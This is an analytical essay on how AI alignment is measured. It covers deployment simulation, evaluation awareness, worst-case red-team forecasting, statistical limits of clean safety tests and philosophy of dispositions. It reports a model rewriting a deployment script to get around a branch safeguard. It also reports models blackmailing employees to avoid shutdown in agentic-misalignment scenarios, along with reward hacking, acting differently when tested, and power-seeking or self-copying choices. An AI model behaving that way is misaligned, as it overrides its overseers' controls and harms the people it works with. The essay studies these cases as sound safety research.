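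The weakness on agentic work matters for measuring alignment targets because some conflicts arise only when a model can act. OpenAI describes one from a simulation of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. A user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch of the code, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. The user's instruction conflicted with the organisation's rule, and short conversations with a 2023 chatbot contain hardly any conflicts like this.

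### Tests that look like tests

Two prompt populations can cover the same topics but differ in whether they look like tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or detectable, that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real use, simulated use and traditional tests, and had separate runs of GPT-5.2 classify each transcript as a test or real. They also counted how often the model's written reasoning before its reply mentioned the people or programs overseeing it.

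| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |

The signs that a conversation was a test were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

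Traditional tests and samples of real use give different weights to the same kinds of prompts. Suppose a model refuses to write fake reviews with probability 0.95 when the request looks like a test and 0.60 when it doesn't. Traditional tests, which consist almost entirely of test-like prompts, will give a refusal rate of about 0.95. If 5% of such requests in real use look like tests, the refusal rate in real use is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60, or about 0.62. Adding more prompts to the test set won't reveal the gap if they all look like tests. Reweighting them won't either, because the set contains no prompts of the other kind to give more weight to.

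Those refusal probabilities are invented, and a model that can recognise a test needn't behave differently in one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a transcript doesn't establish whether it recognised the test while it was answering. But OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *A Model Organism* also describes earlier experiments in which researchers directly altered models' test awareness. Safety-relevant behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions from one model to another, so an analyst can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

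Other tests are harder to spot than OpenAI's. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and public records of real use. When a randomly chosen test transcript was compared with a randomly chosen record of real use, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues also found that how realistic a transcript looks depends on which model wrote the replies. Models from every company judged conversations with Claude models to be more like real use, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the difference. A simulated conversation still contains the old model's earlier replies, so it may not look quite like one that the new model had from the start. The 5.1% in the table doesn't measure this effect, because it comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own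 conversations.

The Astra system card reports that OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Several models produced those records, so the rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI gives more weight to a test in which a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

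Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks and Sol received 73. The gap was about as wide among tasks where neither model mentioned a test in its reasoning. This is some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

It also helps to know where the cues come from. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares test transcripts with the institute's own use of a coding agent, in order to separate cues in the task from cues in the surrounding files and software. A researcher can rewrite an artificial task, but that won't fix an empty folder where a company's code should be.

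### Whose use?

Williams and colleagues sampled only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the API that other companies use to build products, and every conversation with an attached file. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

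These exclusions could matter more for measuring alignment targets than for measuring rates of hate or harassment. A bank that builds an assistant through the API writes its own system message, and a customer may then ask for something the message forbids. HaikuBot, which must answer with one haiku when the user wants three, is a harmless example of this conflict. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations probably contain few such prompts, so they give little evidence about whether a model follows the user or the company that built the product. People may also save their more sensitive questions for Temporary Chats, and excluding those chats would remove some cases where what users want conflicts with what is good for them.

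The Astra results have the opposite gap because they come entirely from OpenAI's own staff at work. OpenAI treats them as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety for customers.

### What to count

Even with complete records, an analyst has to choose a unit to sample. Williams and colleagues sampled individual messages, so a conversation with fifty messages was fifty times as likely to appear in the sample as a conversation with one. Huang and colleagues sampled whole conversations in their study of Claude's values.

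Suppose nine people each send one unwise request, such as the furious resignation letter, and the model does as they ask. A tenth person has three long conversations about putting all his savings into one company's shares. He makes seven requests in each conversation, and each time the model warns him about the risk before doing anything else, as the welfare target requires.

| Unit | Share matching the instruction target | Share matching the welfare target |
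|---|---|---|
| Message | 9 of 30 (30%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Conversation | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| User | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Every row uses the same records, but the welfare target fits better when counting by message, and the instruction target fits better when counting by conversation or user. The right unit depends on the claim. Counting users is right for describing what a typical user experiences, while counting messages is right for estimating how many bad replies a company will produce next month.

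Converting a rate per reply into a rate per conversation requires knowing how often the behaviour repeats within a conversation. GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking was 35.2 per 100,000 replies. With ten replies in every conversation, this would mean about 352 affected conversations per 100,000 if the behaviour never occurred twice in the same one, but only about 35 if it always occurred in all ten replies or none.

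An analyst could also weight prompts by their consequences, so that a question about someone's life savings counts for more than a request to fix typos. The records don't include those weights, so someone has to judge how bad each outcome would be and for whom. That judgment may depend on which of two candidate targets the analyst uses, the user's interests or moral values.

### Prompts that depend on the model

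Real use changes over time. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though the largest changes were between models. Users weren't the only cause, because OpenAI also updated its system message during this time. The system message is part of the prompt, so updating it also changes the prompt population. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations would probably have been better than sampling from the longer periods they used.

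When a model gains a new ability, people may send it prompts that the old records don't contain. If a model can post reviews as well as write them, people will start asking it to post them. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results within the GPT-5 series shouldn't be taken as evidence about a sudden jump in what models can do.

Refusals also change what people ask. Suppose that in one week 100 restaurant owners ask for fake reviews and the model refuses. Forty give up, and the other sixty each try three more wordings, so the records contain 280 harmful requests. A model that wrote the reviews straight away would have received 100. If we count messages, the stricter model's users seem to misbehave nearly three times as often. Over a longer period the difference could reverse, as owners learn that the stricter model won't write fake reviews and recommend the other one to each other.

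The prompts in a sample of real use depend on the model, unlike those in a fixed test. Two models' rates in use therefore differ partly because the models attract different people and requests. Deployment Simulation removes this effect by giving both models the same prompts, but those prompts come from the old model's use. Some of the 280 requests would follow the old model's refusals in the same conversation, which might make the new model refuse more readily than it would have on its own.

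### What frequency hides

Weighting prompts by frequency is useful for estimating, for example, how many people will receive a harmful reply next month. It is less useful for questions about targets, because the prompts that distinguish one target from another may be rare. GPT-5.4's rates for all 20 tracked behaviours add up to about 1,440 per 100,000 replies, so at least 98.5% of its replies had none of them. Many quite different targets, including one that merely forbade these 20 behaviours, would get an excellent match score on a sample of real use.

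The rate for a single behaviour is also hard to interpret. In most cases, a model complies with a harmful request only if somebody makes one, so

$$\text{rate of compliance} = \text{share of harmful requests} \times \text{probability of complying}$$

GPT-5.4 helped with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4 replies per 100,000. A model that gave such help 95% of the time it was asked would have this misbehaviour rate if 12 requests in 100,000 sought it, and so would a model that gave it 1% of the time if 1,140 did. The first model does as users instruct even when the request is harmful, while the second nearly always gives something else priority over the instruction. Both would cause the same number of these harms among these users.

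To tell them apart, an analyst has to count the harmful requests that the model refused as well as those it fulfilled. The analyst could get that count from the same records, but not from a grader that flags only bad replies. The sample may contain no examples of even rarer conflicts. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure events that happen less than about once in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial tests for them.

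### Who can check the forecast?

OpenAI holds the conversations, built the models, chose the 20 behaviours and wrote the graders, and it has a commercial interest in the results. Williams and colleagues published only combined rates to protect privacy, so outsiders can't draw their own sample or try another definition of real use. The forecasts are still worth taking seriously, because the researchers registered their predictions, which limited how far they could adjust the method to suit the outcome, and they reported the failed comparison and the 21-fold miss.

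But checking a forecast after release doesn't check the grader, because GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies both before and after. It also belongs to the same family as the models it graded. If it missed half of all lies about tools in both the simulation and real use, the forecast would match the outcome, but both figures would be half the true rate. An outsider could look for this problem by running a different grader on WildChat, whose conversations are public. Finding out how many such lies ChatGPT's users receive would require access to OpenAI's logs.

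## What does an adversarial worst case measure?

Some behaviour is too rare for Deployment Simulation to measure, so developers also run adversarial tests, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. These tests usually produce a *worst-case measure*, which reports the prompts on which the model does worst within a stated set or search.

People use such results to support three different claims. Suppose a company says its model refuses to write fake restaurant reviews, and a red team tries to prove it wrong.

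- **Existence:** some prompt gets the model to write the reviews.
- **Search:** this red team, with two weeks and a particular method, finds such a prompt.
- **Occurrence:** somebody will get fake reviews from the model in its next million uses.

A successful search proves that some prompt can produce the behaviour. It is weak evidence that the behaviour will occur in use, because customers may never write that prompt. A failed search doesn't rule out either possibility, since a million customers may try many things that the red team didn't. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated searches can find behaviour that is too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss behaviour by testing the wrong prompts.

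### Worst over which prompts?

The worst-case counterpart of the match score is the lowest probability, over a set of prompts $X$, that the model does what the target calls for:

$$W_T(X) = \min_{x \in X} P\big(R(x) \in A_T(x)\big)$$

This formula contains no weights, so a prompt that nobody sends counts as much as one that a million people send. The analyst still has to decide which prompts belong in $X$.

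Suppose $X$ contains every possible text. Under certain assumptions about how a model mixes good and bad behaviour, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, some prompts make that behaviour likely. The minimum would therefore be close to zero for nearly every target. An analyst who rejects a target because the model departs from it on some text would have to reject nearly every other target too.

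The worst case over a smaller set of requests can distinguish between targets, but the result depends on which kinds of request the set includes. The table uses the invented model that fitted the conditional target of following the user's instructions unless that would harm third parties. Each entry is the model's lowest score across the kinds of request in the set.

| Requests in the set | Instruction target | Welfare target | Conditional target |
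|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and harmful | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Routine and unwise | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| All three kinds | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The conditional target does at least as well as the others in every row. But each score is an average over one kind of request, and dividing the requests more finely can lower the minimum but not raise it. If the analyst treats harm to large companies as a separate kind, the conditional target's worst score falls to 0.20, and it may fall further if she looks at individual prompts.

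A worst-case figure is hard to interpret unless the analyst states the limits of the prompt set, such as "English requests of up to 200 words that a customer of this product might send".

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer might test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive many millions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to use the small test to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a larger set will be.

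They start from the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that one fixed prompt, sampled repeatedly, produces a given behaviour. If $B(x)$ is the set of replies to $x$ that show the behaviour, the elicitation probability is

$$p(x) = P\big(R(x) \in B(x)\big)$$

A model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 will usually pass a test that samples one reply, but the request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model complies, is 0.01. This probability gives the analyst some information even about prompts on which the model has not yet failed.

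Jones and colleagues then define $Q(n)$ as the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches:

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(p(x) \geq Q(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}$$

For example, $Q(1{,}000)$ is the elicitation probability that marks the threshold for the top 0.1% of prompts in the population $D$. $Q(n)$ is used as the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts. The true highest value varies between sets of $n$ prompts, and for large $n$ it reaches $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time.

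Jones and colleagues can't measure $Q(100{,}000)$ directly with a test of 1,000 prompts, so they extrapolate. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that the upper tails of many distributions have one of a few simple shapes. They assume a shape for which every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. To estimate that factor, they take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, transform them to $-\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line.

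Suppose the top 1% of test prompts starts at an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third for the worst of 10,000 prompts and again for the worst of 100,000, it will be about 1.8. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then about 1 in 60, although the test may have contained no prompt with a probability above 1 in 10,000.

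To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely several old Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the numbers of requests they tried.

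The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed values. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model too early.

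Another of their experiments is more relevant to alignment targets because nobody in it is trying to make the model misbehave. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One option in each question was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or sensitive information elsewhere. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of choosing that option was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above one half. Those are the questions where a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do on more open-ended prompts.

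### The worst case still has weights

$Q(n)$ is a quantile of a chosen population of prompts, so unlike the minimum over a set, it depends on how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 is of a kind with an elicitation probability of 0.9, and every other prompt has a much lower one. The dangerous prompts are too rare to fill the top 1 in 10,000, so $Q(10{,}000)$ is still low. If their share rises to 1 in 5,000, $Q(10{,}000)$ jumps to 0.9, even though the model hasn't changed.

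Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They studied what happens when the number of prompts grows, but not when the kinds of prompt change. In their misuse experiments, one model wrote both the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same instructions. Real attackers adapt to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The 86% therefore doesn't measure how accurate a forecast would be for prompts people write after release.

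### One chance in 100,000

Even if the population stays the same, rare behaviour becomes likely with enough use. If each use has probability $p$ of producing the behaviour, independently of the others, the chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ uses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 0.5% in a test of 520 prompts and 9.5% in 10,000 uses. In a million uses, the chance is over 99.99%, and we would expect about ten occurrences.

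But two very different models can have the same average of 1 in 100,000. One might have this small chance of misbehaving on every prompt, while the other always misbehaves on 1 prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest. For a million uses of each model, the table shows the three measures that Jones and colleagues forecast.

| Measure | Small chance on every prompt | Certain on a few prompts |
|---|---|---|
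| Highest elicitation probability among the prompts | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Share of prompts with an elicitation probability above one half | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Someone who only wants to know whether the behaviour will occur can treat the two models alike, but the difference matters for inferring a target. The first model's failures look like random slips, which are compatible with any target. The second model's failures suggest a condition that the analyst hasn't found yet, which she might identify by varying the prompts that trigger them.

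### Rare replies to one prompt

Testers often sample only one reply to each prompt, which can hide rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small open models. They compared 10,000 randomly sampled replies with the single reply each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

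| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These measures are very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, a harmless model would still get at least one flag on about 63% of the requests. But the judge flagged Olmo's replies on only 17.9% of the requests, so false alarms alone probably don't explain the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's replies.

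Taking 10,000 samples per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\left[\frac{P(r \mid x)}{q(r \mid x)}\, h(r)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the altered copy, $P$ is the original model, and $h(r)$ is 1 if reply $r$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose every harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. If 100 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply, and the estimate for the original is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of replies to estimate that rate reliably. The researchers found that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Outsiders can't use the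 method on most commercial models because it requires access to a model's internals.

This more efficient method also made it possible to test how much wording matters. Another model reworded each request 25 times, without optimizing it to elicit a harmful reply. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. One such wording can dominate an average over paraphrases, and a test that omitted it would miss nearly all the risk.

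Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and their predictions were fairly accurate. But if rewordings of the same request fell on both sides of that split, this was easier than predicting how a model will respond to a new kind of request. They didn't test models that reason before answering, or conversations of more than one turn.

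### What a clean result rules out

Developers often report that a model passed every prompt in a safety test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, works out what such a result establishes.

If the true rate of harm is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of no harmful replies in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

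$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, this is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. So the clean result is good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 on prompts of that kind, but is compatible with 1 in 1,000. The table gives some of Kaur's figures.

| True rate of harm | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Prompts needed to bring that chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|
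| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Benchmark prompts are rarely independent, because writers often produce many from the same template. By a standard approximation, 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound would then be roughly 1.1%.

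A single harmful reply can be evidence for a higher or a lower rate of harm, depending on which rates are being compared. One harmful reply in 520 favours a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by a factor of about 7, since the higher rate would produce about five. But the same result favours 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 2,000 by a factor of about 1.5. If the reply is genuine, it also proves that the model can produce a harmful reply, a claim that no number of harmless replies could refute.

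The 0.57% bound applies only to the population the 520 prompts came from. Kaur observes that a clean result gives no upper bound for a different population without an assumption linking the two. The harm might occur only on a kind of prompt that users send all the time but the test almost never includes.

The linking assumption can be weaker than identical populations. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use can be at most ten times the rate in the test, and the bound becomes 5.7%. But if some prompts could be 174 times as common, the bound reaches 100%, and the clean result no longer limits the rate in use.

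### How far are benchmarks from real chats?

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real prompts. Their average similarity was 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real prompts on a measure of shared words, and 0.19 and 0.055 on a measure based on meaning.

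Part of that gap may come from the variety of real chats, since two picked at random, such as one about a holiday and one about a spreadsheet, might not be very similar either. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chats. Similar text also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, as Ailem and colleagues found on one benchmark.

Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary use. AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, is meant to resemble what real attackers send, and it could do so even if it is unlike most chats. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

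### When is a failed search reassuring?

Kaur also extends the analysis to skilled red teams, whose prompts are not independent because each one builds on the last. The whole campaign therefore counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts. The important quantity is how much more often the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model than against a safe one.

Suppose a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 9, because it would fail against 90% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, a failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and a success lowers them by about 6%.

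An unbounded search that can defeat every model succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe ones, so its success is no evidence about which kind the analyst has. To measure how well a red team distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones, a developer can try it on a model known to be unsafe, but also has to know how often it succeeds against acceptable models. If the model under test can recognise that it is being tested, a failed search is less reassuring than the formula suggests.

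### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known worst case of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 study of *agentic misalignment*, in which models acting as agents chose harmful actions that nobody had asked for. In one scenario, a model works as an assistant at a fictional company and has an objective. It learns from an email that an employee who may stand in its way is having an affair, and some models blackmailed the employee over it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the motive in such scenarios as avoiding shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs.

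The 96% is close to an elicitation probability, because it comes from running a prepared scenario many times. It doesn't measure how often Opus 4 would blackmail anyone in real use. Measuring that may not have been the aim. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told a journalist that the point of the exercise was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers.

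*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises research of this kind and compares it with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s, when researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. It notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of meeting the objective and put the model under strong pressure. It argues that the scenario shows a model can produce such behaviour but is relatively weak evidence of its propensity to do so in less contrived conditions. *SchemeArena* (2026), a later test of whether agents pursue hidden goals, separates capability from propensity by testing both what agents can do with guidance and what they do on their own.

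Summerfield and colleagues also question what goal the behaviour serves. Researchers often give a model one goal, sometimes telling it to succeed at all costs, and then introduce a conflicting one. A model that wavered between recommending two desserts after contradictory instructions would be doing much the same thing, and nobody would find that sinister. If a model blackmails someone because it has no other way to meet its objective, the behaviour fits the instruction target at least as well as a target of self-preservation.

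They also compare the model to an actor, who can improvise as a gangster without having a gangster's desires, and whose performance doesn't predict their behavior off stage. The comparison is weaker for an agent with access to a real email account. An actor usually knows when the play is over, but a model can only infer this from its prompt, and a blackmail message does the same damage whether or not the model is playing a part.

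### Separating pressure from target

Changing one part of a scenario at a time can help show what drives the behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 35 workplace scenarios because they considered the 2025 ones too few and too contrived. In each, an agent doing routine tasks comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or take away its tools, and an opportunity to respond by misbehaving. They ran each scenario 25 times on ten models, then removed the threat, the opportunity, or both. The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved, as a percentage of runs.

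| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When both were absent, the rate of misbehaviour was between 0 and 1.3% for all ten models. The misbehaviour therefore depends on the kind of situation, and a population of prompts with few such situations would produce little of it. But the scenarios don't force a model to misbehave, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. They can therefore show differences between models, which a search that made every model fail could not.

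The threat made much less difference to some models than to others. Grok misbehaved nearly as often without a threat, and GPT-5.4 mini slightly more often, so resisting threats can't be the main explanation for what those two did. Gemini misbehaved nearly twice as often when a threat accompanied the opportunity. We would expect this from a model protecting its position or its goal, but also from one that is easily swayed by a dramatic turn in the story.

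Zhang and colleagues distinguish a failure of values, in which the model understands the situation and misbehaves anyway, from a failure to understand it. Written reasoning gives some evidence of which occurred, although a model may understand more than it writes down. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs, but only 30% of its responses included reasoning that mentioned the threat and the opportunity, recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and justified the model's choice. So in many of the runs where it misbehaved, its reasoning left out at least one of these steps, though it rarely left out all of them.

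*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* reran the blackmail scenario on specially trained versions of Qwen, an open model. The larger version blackmailed someone in 13 of 120 runs when the prompt had no added statement. When the prompt stated that the scenario was a real deployment, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement appeared, so there was no clear effect. This is some evidence against the idea that the model blackmails people only because it thinks the scenario is fictional. The researchers also tried four goals, but only one raised the rate, and only when it was in the system prompt. That goal put practical results ahead of ethical concerns, which suggests that the model was partly following instructions.

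Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks Opus 4 learned the behaviour mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. That would explain where the behaviour came from, but not whether the model was pursuing survival or completing a familiar plot. To tell these apart, a researcher could keep the threat of shutdown and remove everything that makes the scenario read like a thriller.

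Anthropic also reports that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training used ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it was not enough for agents. The linking assumption that good behaviour in chats would carry over to agents turned out to be false.

Anthropic says every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the 2025 test. The company was trying to pass that test, though it says the training situations it settled on were unlike those in the test. In *AM-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in only 0.2% of runs, and this result is more informative because other researchers wrote the scenarios. Both tests use fictional workplaces, so they don't show what the model would do elsewhere.

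### Do high stakes change the evidence?

Defenders of contrived scenarios can reply that some behaviour is worth knowing about however rare it is. A company about to give an agent access to its email would want to know about any plausible situation in which the agent might blackmail its staff. It could then limit the agent's access without first finding out how often the situation arises.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that the risk could be serious but argue that how bad an outcome would be shouldn't affect how researchers assess the evidence for it. They also find a model much less worrying if it can do harm but has no tendency to, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This is less reassuring if a careless developer tells the model to put results ahead of ethics, as researchers did in the Qwen experiment.

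These positions are compatible once we separate how likely something is from how much evidence we should require before acting. Kaur's analysis separates the two explicitly. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The evidence then has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100 before release is the better choice. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and "safe" means half that, this takes 9,204 prompts with no harmful replies. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the developer would need no further evidence. Higher stakes increase the number of harmless replies the developer should require, but they don't change how much evidence each reply provides about the model.

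## Does a model have a target apart from any prompt population?

Every match score describes a model together with a weighted set of prompts. There are three main positions on whether the model also has a target of its own, which some prompts reveal better than others. On the *relative view*, a claim about a model's target is incomplete unless it specifies a prompt population. On the *profile view*, the basic fact is how the model responds to every possible prompt, and any single target is a summary of those responses. On the *mechanism view*, something inside the model determines its target, and behaviour is only evidence of it.

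The relative view fits how we use many ordinary words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, someone who calls arsenic poisonous normally means that it is poisonous to humans. A berry can be poisonous to dogs and harmless to birds, and neither fact is a matter of opinion. Similarly, the invented model from the earlier example really does fit the instruction target better in everyday use and the welfare target better on red-team prompts. But its response probabilities were the same in both populations, so they are a fact about the model that doesn't depend on how the prompts are weighted.

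The profile view takes those probabilities as the basic fact. A full profile lists the probability of every response to every prompt, without weighting the prompts. Anyone who had it could calculate the match score for any target and any population. Philosophers discuss similar cases as *multi-track* dispositions, single properties that show themselves differently under different conditions. An electron's charge, for example, produces a force that varies with the other charge and its distance. Physicists can compress all these forces into one short formula. A conditional target compressed the invented model's profile, but it is an open question whether a real model's profile can be compressed as well.

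The best support for the mechanism view comes from cases where behaviour misleads. The encyclopedia describes a dead electrical wire connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch it and makes the wire live just in time. Every test would find the wire live, but it is dead until the device acts. The philosopher David Lewis concluded that a disposition depends on an object's *intrinsic* properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings. Roughly, an object is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property that, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the blow to break the object. If a company's software sent any prompt that looked like a test to a safer model, the product would pass its tests, but the model that serves ordinary customers would be no safer.

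The case is harder if the device is inside the object. The philosopher Sungho Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would remove that microstructure if anything struck the object. He says the object isn't fragile, and several other philosophers disagree. A model might likewise acquire an inclination to write fake reviews early in training, and later a habit of refusing that suppresses the inclination whenever someone asks for one. Even with a complete description of this mechanism, supporters of the mechanism view would still have to decide whether the model's target is the inclination alone or the inclination and the habit together.

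### What proportion is enough?

*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) gives an account of dispositions that is close to the definition of a match score. On this account, an object is disposed to do something in given conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that meet those conditions. For a fragile glass, one such case might be a fall from exactly one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness.

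Their argument that fragility depends on the proportion of cases in which an object would break uses a sturdy concrete block with one weak corner. The block withstands heavy blows but would shatter if it were dropped on that corner at exactly the right angle and force. It isn't fragile, so breaking in one case isn't enough. A crystal glass that would survive one particular drop is still fragile, so breaking in every case isn't necessary. A red team that finds a single working prompt may have found something like the weak corner. That prompt matters a great deal if attackers can find it too, but it isn't enough to make the model disposed to misbehave.

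Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, considers an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however anyone drops it. If a case counted toward its fragility only when the object would definitely break, no case would count, and the object would not be fragile. She therefore treats each case as one complete course of events, including the outcomes of chance events. A match score does much the same by averaging over both prompts and repeated tries.

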